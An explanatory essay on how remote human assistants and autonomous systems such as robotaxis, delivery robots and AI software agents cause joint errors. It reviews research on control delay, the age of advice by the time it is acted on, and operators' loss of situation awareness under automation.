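# How remote human assistants and autonomous systems cause errors together

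## What remote assistance is and what counts as a joint error

Remote assistance is help that a person in another location gives now and then to a machine that otherwise runs by itself. Robotaxi companies depend on it, and so do people who delegate programming or office work to AI agents. The help usually lets a stuck machine continue, but occasionally the person and the machine together cause a joint error, which is a failure that neither would have caused alone.

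In an invented example, a delivery robot stops at a kerb because a sheet of plastic is hanging over the crossing. The robot's software classifies the sheet as an obstacle and finds no way round it, so it sends a still picture from the front camera to a remote assistant in another city, with the question "Proceed?". The assistant sees the plastic and an empty road, and presses "Yes". By the time her answer takes effect, the picture is five seconds old and a car has turned into the street from the left, outside the frame. One of the robot's side sensors has detected something moving, but the software applies the "Yes" to everything it has flagged near the crossing. The robot rolls off the kerb and the car hits it.

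The woman is a remote assistant. The robot made an escalation when it paused and passed its decision to her. It had first reached what vehicle engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash when a trip cannot continue. Latency is the time a signal takes between the machine and the assistant, here perhaps a fifth of a second each way. Answer age is the time between the camera capturing the picture and the robot acting on the reply, here five seconds. A car at 30 km/h travels less than two metres in a fifth of a second and more than forty in five seconds. The woman lacked situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what comes next. She perceived the plastic but could not predict the path of a car she had never seen.

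### Advising, driving and approving

The usual terms for road vehicles come from *J3016* (2021), a set of definitions from SAE International, a society of automotive engineers. It defines remote assistance as "information or advice" that a distant person gives a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The vehicle still does all of the driving. In one example, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and the assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to go on. In another, the assistant supplies a new path around roadworks. In remote driving, the distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and has authority to overrule the vehicle's software. Many people call this teleoperation, a word SAE International avoids because its meaning varies in the literature.

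These are roles, and one person may hold them in turn during a single trip. This is practical because advice sometimes fails, and the person already studying the scene is the obvious candidate to take over. Companies differ on whether to allow it. The truck company Aurora (2026), one of seven firms that answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff, wrote that its specialists cannot drive a truck remotely. Tesla, answering the same questions, said its operators normally advise the car but, as a last resort, may take direct control when it is moving at 2 mph or less and then drive it at up to 10 mph.

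*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by where the person's input goes in the vehicle. The person is assisting if their input feeds the software that perceives and plans, and driving if it goes directly to the controllers or actuators. The equipment they use does not determine their role. In the paper's example, an assistant turns a steering wheel to show how to get past an odd shape on the road. The vehicle uses the movement as a hint about what the shape is and does its own steering, so the person has only assisted.

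Phil Koopman, who works on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the line matters much less than the industry claims. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, he points out that an assistant may have to judge whether a shape in the road is a person, or whether a car may move after a crash. Those are driving decisions whatever the job is called, and the test is whether a wrong one can hurt somebody. This test is more useful for joint errors, since the robot's "Yes" was only advice. The official terms are also still changing. A UN working group could not agree on definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", and a proposed revision treats the two as equivalent, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

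Software agents add a third form, in which a person approves or corrects a step. The agent works through a task by itself, editing files, running commands or sending messages, and stops at certain points to show somebody its proposed next step. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, observe that users often can only choose between letting the agent run to the end and approving every step. The approver may be sitting at the computer on which the agent runs, but is as far from the scene as the woman in the office, because they see a proposed command or a summary and not the files the agent has read. Network latency hardly matters here, but answer age still does. If an agent proposes a step at midnight and a person approves it at nine in the morning, the files may have changed in between.

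### The assistance cycle

All three forms follow the same cycle. The system detects trouble and sends the person partial information about the situation. The person interprets it and replies, and the system interprets the reply and acts. In remote driving, this cycle repeats many times a second. Information can be lost at any step. Safety analysts sometimes examine such exchanges one message at a time. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) does this for a hypothetical air traffic control system, checking each exchange between controller and software against a list of generic faults.

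A system requests help only with problems it can recognise. The robot flagged the plastic and not the car, so the question was about the plastic. Systems also differ in when they request help. Under guidance from AVSC (2023), a consortium of autonomous vehicle companies, a vehicle that exceeds its design limits goes to a minimal risk condition and can request help. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, also assume that assistance has to start from a stopped vehicle. (Hans works for a company that sells remote driving, the rival approach.) Waymo wrote to Markey that its cars also send requests when they could confidently proceed, and that they keep making their own decisions while they wait.

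The remote assistant then receives less information than the vehicle's sensors collected. The sensors produce far more data than a mobile network can carry, so software on board encodes the data, and software at the other end decodes it and often alters it again for display. Side views, sound and the minute before the stop may all be lost. An agent's summary of its own work also leaves things out, and the person approving the work may have no easy way to find out what is missing.

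The remote assistant then has to build situation awareness from nothing. A driver who reaches a junction has been watching the street and knows that a van was behind, whereas an assistant joins partway through and often has only a few seconds to respond. The assistant is also limited to the replies the interface offers, and can't use two buttons to say "the plastic is harmless, but I can't see to the left".

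Finally, the system has to interpret the reply, and it may take a small answer to mean more than the assistant intended. Shi and colleagues warn that when an assistant marks an area as drivable, the vehicle may ignore an object it had already detected there. They want the assistant to keep watching whenever advice takes a vehicle outside the conditions it was designed for. With direct control, the similar danger is that an input does not do what the person expects. A drone crashed this way near Nogales, Arizona, in 2006 after its pilot changed control consoles. The connection may also fail during a maneuver. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe a remote operator guiding a car through roadworks that its own software cannot handle. If the connection degrades, the operator cannot bring the car to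 a proper stop, and quite possibly the software cannot either.

The difference between latency and answer age is clearest at this last step. Waymo reported a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, but put the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds". In response to concerns about old answers, the companies say the vehicle checks every suggestion against its current sensor data. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the assistant's view was out of date. This check is probably the most important safeguard in the cycle, but it does not always work. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites federal investigators' finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on an assistant's incorrect information.

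### Two tests for a joint error

An accident involving a person and a machine is a joint error if the machine would have stayed safe on its own and a person with a full view and continuous control would have acted correctly. In such cases, the failure came from the way the two worked together. Many accidents that involve both a person and a machine don't meet these conditions. The robot's accident does, because the robot would have stayed on the kerb if it had received no reply, and anyone standing there with the controls would have looked left.

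| | A person with full view and control would have acted rightly | That person would have erred too |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine alone would have stayed safe** | Joint error | Bad advice that a better view would not have cured |
| **Machine alone would have failed** | Failed rescue | A situation that defeats both |

Robot accidents in general seem to commonly involve several failures that cause harm only in combination. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a method for attributing blame among autonomous systems, draws on 42 public records of robot accidents. In every incident with several failures, the harm required all of them. Most of the records concern workplaces, so they are only loosely comparable to remote assistance.

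Both tests are hard to apply after a real accident. "Left alone" is ambiguous. For the robot it means sitting on a kerb, which is very safe, but for a car it can mean stopping in a traffic lane, which can be more dangerous. Brettin and colleagues stress that a minimal risk condition may still carry more risk than people would accept. Some of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its link and brakes in a straight line on a city street with another vehicle behind it, and judged that the manoeuvre could be unsafe. The software might also have resolved the request without help. Waymo reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant replies, so the right comparison may be with what the software would have decided seconds later.

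*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a method that re-runs a crash scene in simulation with particular obstacles removed and checks whether the outcome changes. It treats the vehicle's controller as a black box. An investigator could in principle remove the remote assistant's reply in the same way. They would need the original software and sensor logs, which the company holds, and a guess about how the other road users would have behaved.

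Investigators can't re-run a person's decision, so the second test relies on a hypothetical assistant, and they have to decide how skilled and alert that assistant would be. Hindsight can make them expect too much, because once they know about the car, it seems obvious that anyone would have looked left. The evidence is usually thin as well. The vehicle's log may hold a far better picture than the one on the assistant's screen, and an investigator who works from the log will judge the assistant too harshly. For software agents, Wang and colleagues note that public incident records capture the interaction between person and system less consistently than almost anything else. Investigators will therefore often be able to conclude only that an error was probably joint.

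Where both tests are met, "human error" and "machine error" are both poor labels, because the person would have acted correctly with a proper view and the machine would have stayed safe without the reply. In practice the person tends to get the blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's phrase for this, the "moral crumple zone". Drawing on aviation, Elish argues that certification covers the autopilot but not its interaction with the pilot, so when the autopilot has worked as certified, the pilot is the only part left that can have malfunctioned. Koopman would hold the manufacturer liable, arguing that a computer driver that accepts bad advice is at fault for accepting it. That may well be a good legal rule for deciding who pays, but it doesn't explain the crash. The label also affects what gets fixed. "Human error" leads to retraining the woman in the office,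 and "machine error" leads to a better plastic-sheet detector. Neither would give her a view to the left or make her answer expire after two seconds.

### The missing record of successful interventions

Interventions also prevent harm. Suppose on another day the plastic sheet covers an open trench, and the woman spots the trench's edge and presses "No". The robot waits and no accident happens, so nobody writes a report.

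Aviation has the same gap. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA study, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) observe that the judgements which keep a flight uneventful are "rarely collected or analyzed". Pilots and controllers told them that they don't report coping with routine disturbances because they see it as part of the job. The study recalls the statistician Abraham Wald, who concluded during the Second World War that Allied aircraft should be armoured where returning planes had no bullet holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Accident files have the opposite bias to Wald's sample of surviving planes, since they leave out the flights that ended safely.

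Figures from aviation give a rough idea of the scale. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), from the pilots' union ALPA, reports that pilots manage malfunctions on 20 percent of normal flights and that the world's jets made about 629,000 successful flights for each accident from 2007 to 2016. That works out to roughly 126,000 interventions per accident. ALPA's own figure is 157,000 for each accident to which human error contributed, which fits if human error contributes to 80 percent of accidents, the upper figure that Holbrook and colleagues give. These figures count malfunctions managed, not crashes averted, and pilots have a full view and continuous control that remote assistants lack. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how good remote assistants are, but they show how heavily accident records can underrepresent successful interventions.

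Waymo, Tesla and Aurora all told Senator Edward J. Markey that they log or record remote sessions with their road vehicles, but those records are private. All seven companies he asked refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, according to his office. Markey also asked for every crash or near miss in which assistance played a part. Waymo declined on grounds of confidentiality, and Aurora repeated that its specialists only advise. Outsiders therefore know neither the number of rescues nor the number of joint errors. Accident cases can show how joint errors happen, but not whether remote assistance does more good than harm. A count of sessions would not answer that question either, because many requests lapse before anyone answers and so have no effect. Researchers would need to apply the first test (what the machine would have done alone) to a fair sample of the sessions in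 which nothing went wrong.

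## Delayed control and delayed advice, from 1960s experiments to today's networks

Engineers began studying remote control under delay because they wanted to use mechanical arms in space. Black (1970) notes in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* that a signal relayed by satellite takes five to six seconds to reach the Moon and return. It wasn't obvious that a person on Earth could do careful work with that delay. In *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, Adams (1961) had people follow a wandering target using a control with a built-in lag. Two researchers at MIT then tested a task closer to real work.

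### Move and wait

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, asked people to pick up a small block with a remote hand that could only move in two directions and grip. They compared performance with no delay and with delays of 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. Operators took longer when there was a delay, mainly because they stopped after each move to see its result before making the next. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, called this strategy "move-and-wait" and reported that most operators adopted it of their own accord.

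Because people did this so regularly, the researchers could predict how long a delayed task would take from trials without any delay. In outline:

time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

The number of waits depends on how many separate moves the person makes without watching the result, and an experimenter can count these moves in a trial without delay. Suppose a task normally takes 6 seconds and needs three such moves. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a delay of 3.2 seconds raises the total to about 16 seconds. More precise tasks need more moves, so delay adds more time to them.

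Black, a student of Sheridan's, checked whether this held for a realistic arm that could move and turn in every direction. He produced a 3.5-second delay by threading one videotape through two recorders, so that the second played back what the first had just recorded. Three students stacked blocks, moved pegs between holes and fitted plates over pegs, in 360 trials. All three settled on move-and-wait without instruction, and their total time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. Their first moves went too far in every direction, though less so with practice. The delay slowed them most in the final positioning, where each small adjustment needed its own wait. Even holding still was hard, because breathing moved the hand control enough to spoil a careful alignment.

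Move-and-wait improves accuracy by taking more time, and it relies on the scene staying the same during each wait, which is true of a wooden block but not of a street. Korte, Nair and colleagues (2014), in *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, tested what happens when people can't take the extra time. Twelve men guided a robot arm through a course of eight gates with added delays of up to 2.5 seconds. At their own pace, they generally took longer as the delay grew, while their accuracy showed no clear trend. When a 90-second limit and a series of beeps set the pace, their average error rose fairly steadily with the delay, though the differences were not statistically significant for the group as a whole. Driving in traffic is much more like the paced condition.

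### Why continuous correction overshoots

An operator who doesn't wait to see the result of each correction tends to correct the same error twice. Suppose a remote arm has to move 10 cm to the right to reach a mark, and the picture on the operator's screen is one second old. Once a second, the operator orders the arm to move the full distance shown on the screen, and the arm completes the move within that second.

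| Second | Where the arm really is | What the screen shows | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm short | 10 cm short | 10 cm right |
| 1 | On the mark | 10 cm short | 10 cm right |
| 2 | 10 cm past | On the mark | None |
| 3 | 10 cm past | 10 cm past | 10 cm left |
| 4 | On the mark | 10 cm past | 10 cm left |
| 5 | 10 cm short | On the mark | None |
| 6 | 10 cm short | 10 cm short | 10 cm right |

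The mistake happens at second 1, when the arm has arrived but the screen still shows the old gap, so the operator closes it again. Every order is right for the picture on the screen, but by second 6 everything is back where it started, and the arm will swing back and forth for as long as the operator keeps correcting it this way.

If the operator corrects half of the visible error each time, the arm overshoots by 2.5 cm and then settles. If they correct by more than the full error, the swings grow. If they give the first order and then wait, they see at second 2 that the arm is on the mark. So a person can cope with delay by making smaller or less frequent corrections, but both methods are slow.

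Steering a car is harder than this because the wheel sets the car's direction rather than its position. If the car points slightly the wrong way, it drifts further off course while the driver waits for a new image.

Control engineers express the same limit as bandwidth, meaning how rapidly an error can change while the operator can still correct it. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* treats delay as a cap on this bandwidth and supports the analysis with a tracking experiment on a human operator. Delay limits bandwidth because a late correction can make a fast-changing error worse. For example, if a car sways from side to side once a second and the driver's corrections arrive half a second late, each one pushes the car further out because it has already swung to the other side.

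Practice doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *Effects of Onset Latency and Robot Speed Delays on Mimicry-Control Teleoperation*, Rakita, Mutlu and Gleicher (2020) had people control a robot arm by moving their own, to tidy away toys, stir a cake pan and trace handwriting. In some trials the robot started late, with total latencies of 250, 500 or 750 milliseconds. In others it started promptly but moved slowly, with the speed set to give similar delays. The participants quickly learned to work with a slow robot but found no good way to work with one that started late. They had at most a minute for each task, and stirring and tracing are smooth movements that don't divide easily into separate steps, which may explain the apparent inconsistency with the MIT results.

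### Remote driving and the 300-millisecond figure

People who write about remote driving often quote a delay of 300 milliseconds as the point at which it becomes dangerous, but the figure means something more limited. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey quotes it this way, citing a 2019 simulator study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) gives a full account of the study, which supports only the narrower meaning.

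Twenty-eight licensed drivers used a simulator with a steering wheel and three screens. They drove a slalom between pylons, followed a winding road and parked between two cars. They did each task with no added latency, with 150 milliseconds added each way and with 300 milliseconds added each way. Adding 150 milliseconds each way makes a round-trip delay of 300 milliseconds. The simulator itself added another 67, so drivers in that condition experienced a delay of about 367 milliseconds.

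The effect depended heavily on the task. In the slalom, median speed fell from 20 km/h without added latency to 18 with the 300-millisecond round trip and 15 with the 600-millisecond one, and the drivers turned the wheel further as the delay grew. On the winding road, the shorter delay made little difference to their driving. In parking, at around 4 km/h, neither delay had a significant effect. The drivers' ratings of their overall workload rose with the delay, from 4.5 to 7.5 to 13. Neumeier concluded that a round trip below 300 milliseconds is good enough for trained operators, but warned that even this could be too much in a task like the slalom.

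Researchers have thus used 300 milliseconds both as the point where delay becomes dangerous and as an acceptable delay. Neumeier's 2019 conference slides, *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, had listed 250 milliseconds as the maximum and 300 as "tolerable". Other researchers' limits run from about 170 to 500 milliseconds, depending on the speed and the task. It seems better to treat 300 as a rough guide for one kind of driving than as a safety standard. Even Tesla's cap on remote driving, 10 mph (16 km/h), is within the slalom's speed range.

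Neumeier also proposes an algorithm that recommends a lower speed as latency rises. This is roughly the driving equivalent of move-and-wait, since a slower car travels less far during the delay.

### Why variable delay is harder

A driver can learn to compensate partly for a constant delay. If the car always responds a third of a second late, the driver can turn the wheel a third of a second early. When the delay keeps changing, the driver has no fixed amount to allow for. At 50 km/h, an increase in delay from 100 to 300 milliseconds means that a steering command takes effect nearly three metres further along the road.

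Mobile networks produce this kind of variation. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) list location, congestion and weather among the causes, and add that operators' reaction times also vary. They propose an "act-and-wait" controller for remotely driven vehicles, which automatically applies the idea behind the operators' old habit.

The evidence that variable delays do harm is fairly good but not uniform. Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, cite several earlier studies in which people tolerated small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. In the gate experiment by Korte and colleagues, errors were consistently larger when the delays came in random order than when they increased step by step, even though participants had more practice by the time they did the random trials. Neumeier could not confirm the effect.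 In one run, his drivers faced one-way latency that changed between sections of road, ranging from 0 to 250 milliseconds, but the comparison is weak because that road was different from the others and they drove it faster.

An engineer can make a variable delay constant by holding each video frame until its delay matches that of the slowest frames. The driver then sees video that is steadier but older.

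### Where the delay arises, and what predictive displays do about it

Much of the delay arises outside the network. Cauchi and colleagues measured the parts separately in Modena, Italy. Getting a video frame from the camera to the screen took 150 to 160 milliseconds in the laboratory, most of it presumably spent capturing, encoding, decoding and displaying the image. Typical transmission then added 18 to 20 milliseconds over 5G, about a ninth of the total, or 2 to 3 milliseconds over a dedicated roadside radio system. The researchers judge the total delay acceptable for remote driving, although it slightly exceeds the usual target they give, 100 to 150 milliseconds.

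The network matters more when the vehicle sends more data. In *FleetAgent*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that uncompressed camera images of about 25 megabytes took 800 to 1,000 milliseconds over public 5G, while a 40-kilobyte message listing lanes, nearby objects and the car's planned path took 80 to 200 milliseconds. The smaller message arrives sooner because it leaves out most of the scene, so an assistant can't notice anything the car's software didn't list.

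A predictive display draws the vehicle on top of the delayed picture, either where it should be by now or where it will be when the next command arrives. The computer at the operator's desk can calculate these positions from the commands the operator has sent and a rough model of how the vehicle responds to them. In the example of the arm, the display would show the arm on the mark at second 1, and the operator would not order the second move. *Space teleoperation through time delay* (Sheridan, 1993), a review of thirty years of this research, includes demonstrations of such displays.

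A predictive display can restore immediate feedback about the operator's own actions if its model of the vehicle is good. On an icy road, it may show the operator's car in the wrong place. It helps much less with other road users, because it can extend the path of a cyclist who is already in the picture but can't show a child who stepped off the pavement after the image was captured.

Sheridan also describes a more thorough remedy called supervisory control. The person sets a goal and a computer beside the arm makes the rapid corrections, so the signal delay is no longer part of the control loop. Remote assistance for robotaxis is a version of this, because the car steers and brakes using its own sensor data, which is only a fraction of a second old. This largely eliminates the kind of oscillation shown in the table.

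### When a correct answer becomes false

When control is delayed, the person's correction arrives late and pushes the vehicle off course. Delayed advice can fail even if it was correct for the picture the person saw, because the scene has changed by the time the vehicle acts on it.

How quickly an answer becomes false depends on what it was about. "That object is an empty bag" will probably still be true in a minute, and "The lane is closed" may hold all day. "There is a gap in the traffic" can become false in a second or two, so a delay of a few seconds, harmless for the other two answers, can be lethal here.

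The assistant is also less likely to notice that the picture is old. Rank, Shi and colleagues (2010), in *Perception of Delay in Haptic Telepresence Systems*, had people push a handle back and forth against a simulated spring whose resistance lagged behind their hand. People could detect lags of around 40 milliseconds, and smaller ones when they moved faster or further, which suggests that they sense delay through their own movements. A remote driver gets this kind of cue whenever they turn the wheel and the view turns late. An assistant who looks at a street and presses a button makes no movement that should shift the view, so an image from three seconds ago may look as live as a current one.

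The companies that answered Senator Edward J. Markey in 2026 reported latencies in the same general range as those in the driving experiments. The table gives the one-way figures that his office published, and a dash means its report contains no such figure.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms | – |
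| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to assistant, 80 ms back | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office sets these numbers beside the 300-millisecond figure, which is misleading in two ways. First, it compares one-way times with a round trip. Doubled, Waymo's figures become 300 and 500 milliseconds and Nuro's becomes 400, while Motional's two directions add up to 380, so none of the three is below Neumeier's limit for continuous driving. Second, these companies mostly give advice, to which the limit does not apply. The office acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance. Probably no single number could be right, because the risk depends on the whole answer age and on how fast the relevant part of the scene can change.

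A network delay of 250 milliseconds each way would seriously handicap someone driving a car remotely at 35 mph. The car covers 15.6 metres a second, or about 3.9 metres in 250 milliseconds, so the driver would always see it 3.9 metres behind its true position. Their steering would take effect after the car had travelled another 3.9 metres, plus whatever distance it covered while they reacted.

Now suppose that a robotaxi is waiting to turn across traffic and asks an assistant whether the road is clear, over the same link. The assistant takes 5 seconds to look and answer:

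answer age = 0.25 s for the picture + 5 s for the person + 0.25 s for the reply = 5.5 s

The network accounts for half a second of this, or about a tenth. In 5.5 seconds, another car at 35 mph travels 86 metres. The assistant's "yes" is reliable only if the picture showed at least that much empty road, and in practice more, because the robotaxi still has to complete the turn. If the turn takes 4 seconds, the required distance is nearly 150 metres. The robotaxi may detect the approaching car in its current sensor data, but the assistant's answer is based on the earlier picture.

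### What faster links can repair

Faster and steadier links help remote driving. A shorter delay leaves less time for repeated corrections to accumulate, lets the driver correct quicker disturbances and permits a higher speed for the same margin of error. But a better link can't remove all of the delay, because the camera, encoder and screen cause much of it and distance imposes a minimum. Light in an optical fibre would need about 56 milliseconds to travel in a straight line from San Francisco to Manila. Waymo has assistants in the Philippines, so distance could account for around half of the 100-millisecond difference between its overseas and domestic delay figures.

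For advice, reducing network delay helps much less, and it is better to save time elsewhere. An assistant who answers one second sooner reduces the age of the answer by twice as much as removing the network delay would. Tools intended to help the assistant can also take up the time saved on the network. The *FleetAgent* system of Peng and colleagues sends compact messages to an AI model, which describes the scene so that an assistant can understand it quickly. This saves less than a second of transmission compared with sending raw images, but the model takes 4.4 seconds on average to produce its description. The description is therefore more than four seconds old when it appears, though the delay may still be worthwhile if the assistant would otherwise have taken much longer to work out what was happening.

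A faster link would not help when a software approval waits overnight. For the robotaxi at the junction, even a link with no delay would only cut the age of the answer from 5.5 seconds to 5. By the time the answer arrived, the other car would still have travelled 78 metres since the camera took the picture.

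## Why occasional supervisors lose track of the situation, in research since the 1980s

In the robotaxi example, the assistant took five seconds to look at the street and answer, ten times as long as the network took to carry the signals. Psychologists were studying this human delay long before robotaxis existed. They mostly studied power stations, factories and cockpits, where people watched automatic equipment and took over when it failed.

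### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, including the rare faults nobody planned for. These faults are the hardest part of the job, and automation also takes away the routine work that used to prepare operators for them.

Supervisors who rarely take control lose some of their skill. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few actions, while a novice overshoots the target and swings back and forth around it, much like the operator of the delayed arm. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice. When the readings swing, the expert can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last correction was wrong. Their knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too.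 Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

Operators who step in only occasionally also lose track of what the plant is doing. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process and work out what was likely to happen next and what they would do about it. Someone who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds has had no time to do this and must decide on minimal information.

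Telling people to keep watching doesn't help much. Even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

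Bainbridge argued from experience and other people's studies, and parts of the argument fit remote assistance better than others. Bainbridge accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, and an assistant for a large robotaxi fleet may answer requests all day. That assistant probably has the general skill but still lacks the quarter of an hour to prepare, because every request comes from a different street.

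Loss of skill is a bigger worry where direct driving is a last resort, as at Tesla. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) found that the first 200 km are a critical learning phase for remote drivers, who tend to brake late for traffic signs during it. Harsh braking was among the most frequent problems. An assistant who takes the wheel only to move a stuck car a few metres would need years to cover 200 km. This fits Bainbridge's last irony, that the automated systems that need people least often may need to spend the most on training them.

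### Endsley's three levels and the out-of-the-loop experiments

Mica Endsley, whose early research was on military pilots, developed a way to measure what operators know about their situation. Endsley's model of situation awareness has three levels: perception (a driver notices a cyclist glancing over one shoulder), comprehension (the driver understands that the cyclist means to turn) and projection (the driver expects the cyclist to cross the car's path in about two seconds). Researchers measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation, asking the participant what is happening and what will happen next, and comparing the answers with the simulator's record.

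The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of this awareness under automation. In slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, the term covers losing track of the state of the automation or of whatever the automation controls.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris tested whether losing track of the situation depends on how much the machine does. People worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. After the program failed, the researchers measured how long people took to decide without it. They compared five levels of automation, which MITRE, a US research organisation, describes as follows.

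| Level | What the program does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Decides and acts |
| Decision support | Suggests | Decides and acts |
| Consensual AI | Decides and acts | Agrees first |
| Monitored AI | Decides and acts | Can only veto |
| Full automation | Decides and acts | Nothing |

People with poor awareness were slower to decide after the failure. How much control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from solving a problem to watching a program solve it. A person's role at the consensual and monitored levels of automation is much like approving or vetoing a software agent's next step.

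In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber compared the effects of automating different parts of a task. The thirty participants recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the actions for them.

### How far the finding extends

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a general version of this result in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They argue that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens performance when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

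The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from +1 (more automation always went with better results) to −1 (always with worse). The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a failure. For situation awareness it was −0.29, but results varied, with a loss in five experiments, no effect in four and a gain in two. Performance after a failure suffered most when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. The correlation there reached −0.90, though it came from at most six experiments. A button marked "Proceed?" belongs to this riskier kind of automation, because the software has already chosen what to do.

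Fourteen of the 18 experiments tested students, so the result may not apply to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scale simulator. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, and their handling of failures didn't get worse.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested something else. The automation, a computerised system that guided crews through procedures, never failed. The fault was in a plant valve, and good guidance might well help a crew deal with that. The awareness test covered which measurements mattered, not their current values. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings also suggested that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning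 maintained their conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

The objection about the valve seems the strongest, since a test of what happens when automation fails has to include a failure. But Wickens and colleagues concede that their evidence includes few studies of real operators in complex settings, and they call the question open. The effect is reasonably well established for simple laboratory tasks but uncertain for trained professionals. Neither side tested remote assistants, who usually haven't been watching the automation before it requests help.

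### What a person called in cold is missing

Someone who watches a robot continuously has to notice trouble unaided. In the study design of *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), participants watch a simulated tracked robot explore difficult terrain and give it a waypoint when they judge that it needs one. A remote assistant is alerted by software but has not seen what led up to the alert. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) said that the vehicle usually sends a notification, which the operator checks and confirms before connecting and starting to assess the scene.

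A plant operator called to an alarm starts with more context than a remote assistant does, because the operator already knows the plant. Even a driver dozing behind the wheel has felt the car slow down.

Much of what a person on the spot would notice never reaches the screen. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Hobbs's review of the human side of flying drones, describes camera views as narrow as a "soda straw". One pilot told Hobbs about an aircraft that should have levelled off at 5,000 feet but kept climbing because its throttle was stuck. The pilot would have felt the climb in a cockpit, but with only digital gauges and a delayed link, they didn't notice it until the aircraft was 300 feet too high. Merlin's *Human Factors in Accidents Involving Remotely Piloted Aircraft* quotes another remote pilot, who said flying remotely was like having "lost four of my five senses". They couldn't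 hear the engine, feel the aircraft accelerate or smell a fuel leak.

A vehicle's other sensors can make up for some of this. Radar and laser scanners detect things a driver would miss, and the software can mark the ones it recognises on the assistant's display.

The software's question also affects where the assistant looks, as with the plastic sheet at the crossing. A narrow question saves time if the software has identified the real problem but is dangerous otherwise.

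### How long it takes to build awareness

People grasp the gist of a picture in a fraction of a second, but understanding traffic takes much longer. Lu and colleagues (2017) showed people videos of a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the positions of the cars. Viewers needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and at least 20 seconds to judge the other cars' speeds relative to their own. Fisher and colleagues (2007) found that drivers took around 8 seconds to notice hazards that were only beginning to develop.

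In experiments, drivers of partly automated cars have taken about 3 to 8 seconds to resume control, but they were sitting in the car and probably had some sense of the road already. For remote operators, the best figures come from field trials of off-road robots by Scholtz and colleagues (2004). Operators needed about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the robot reported that its planned route had failed, and an average of 162 seconds when it asked for help but couldn't give a cause. Some of this difference may arise because problems a robot can't identify are also harder for people, but it still suggests that a stated cause can save a lot of time.

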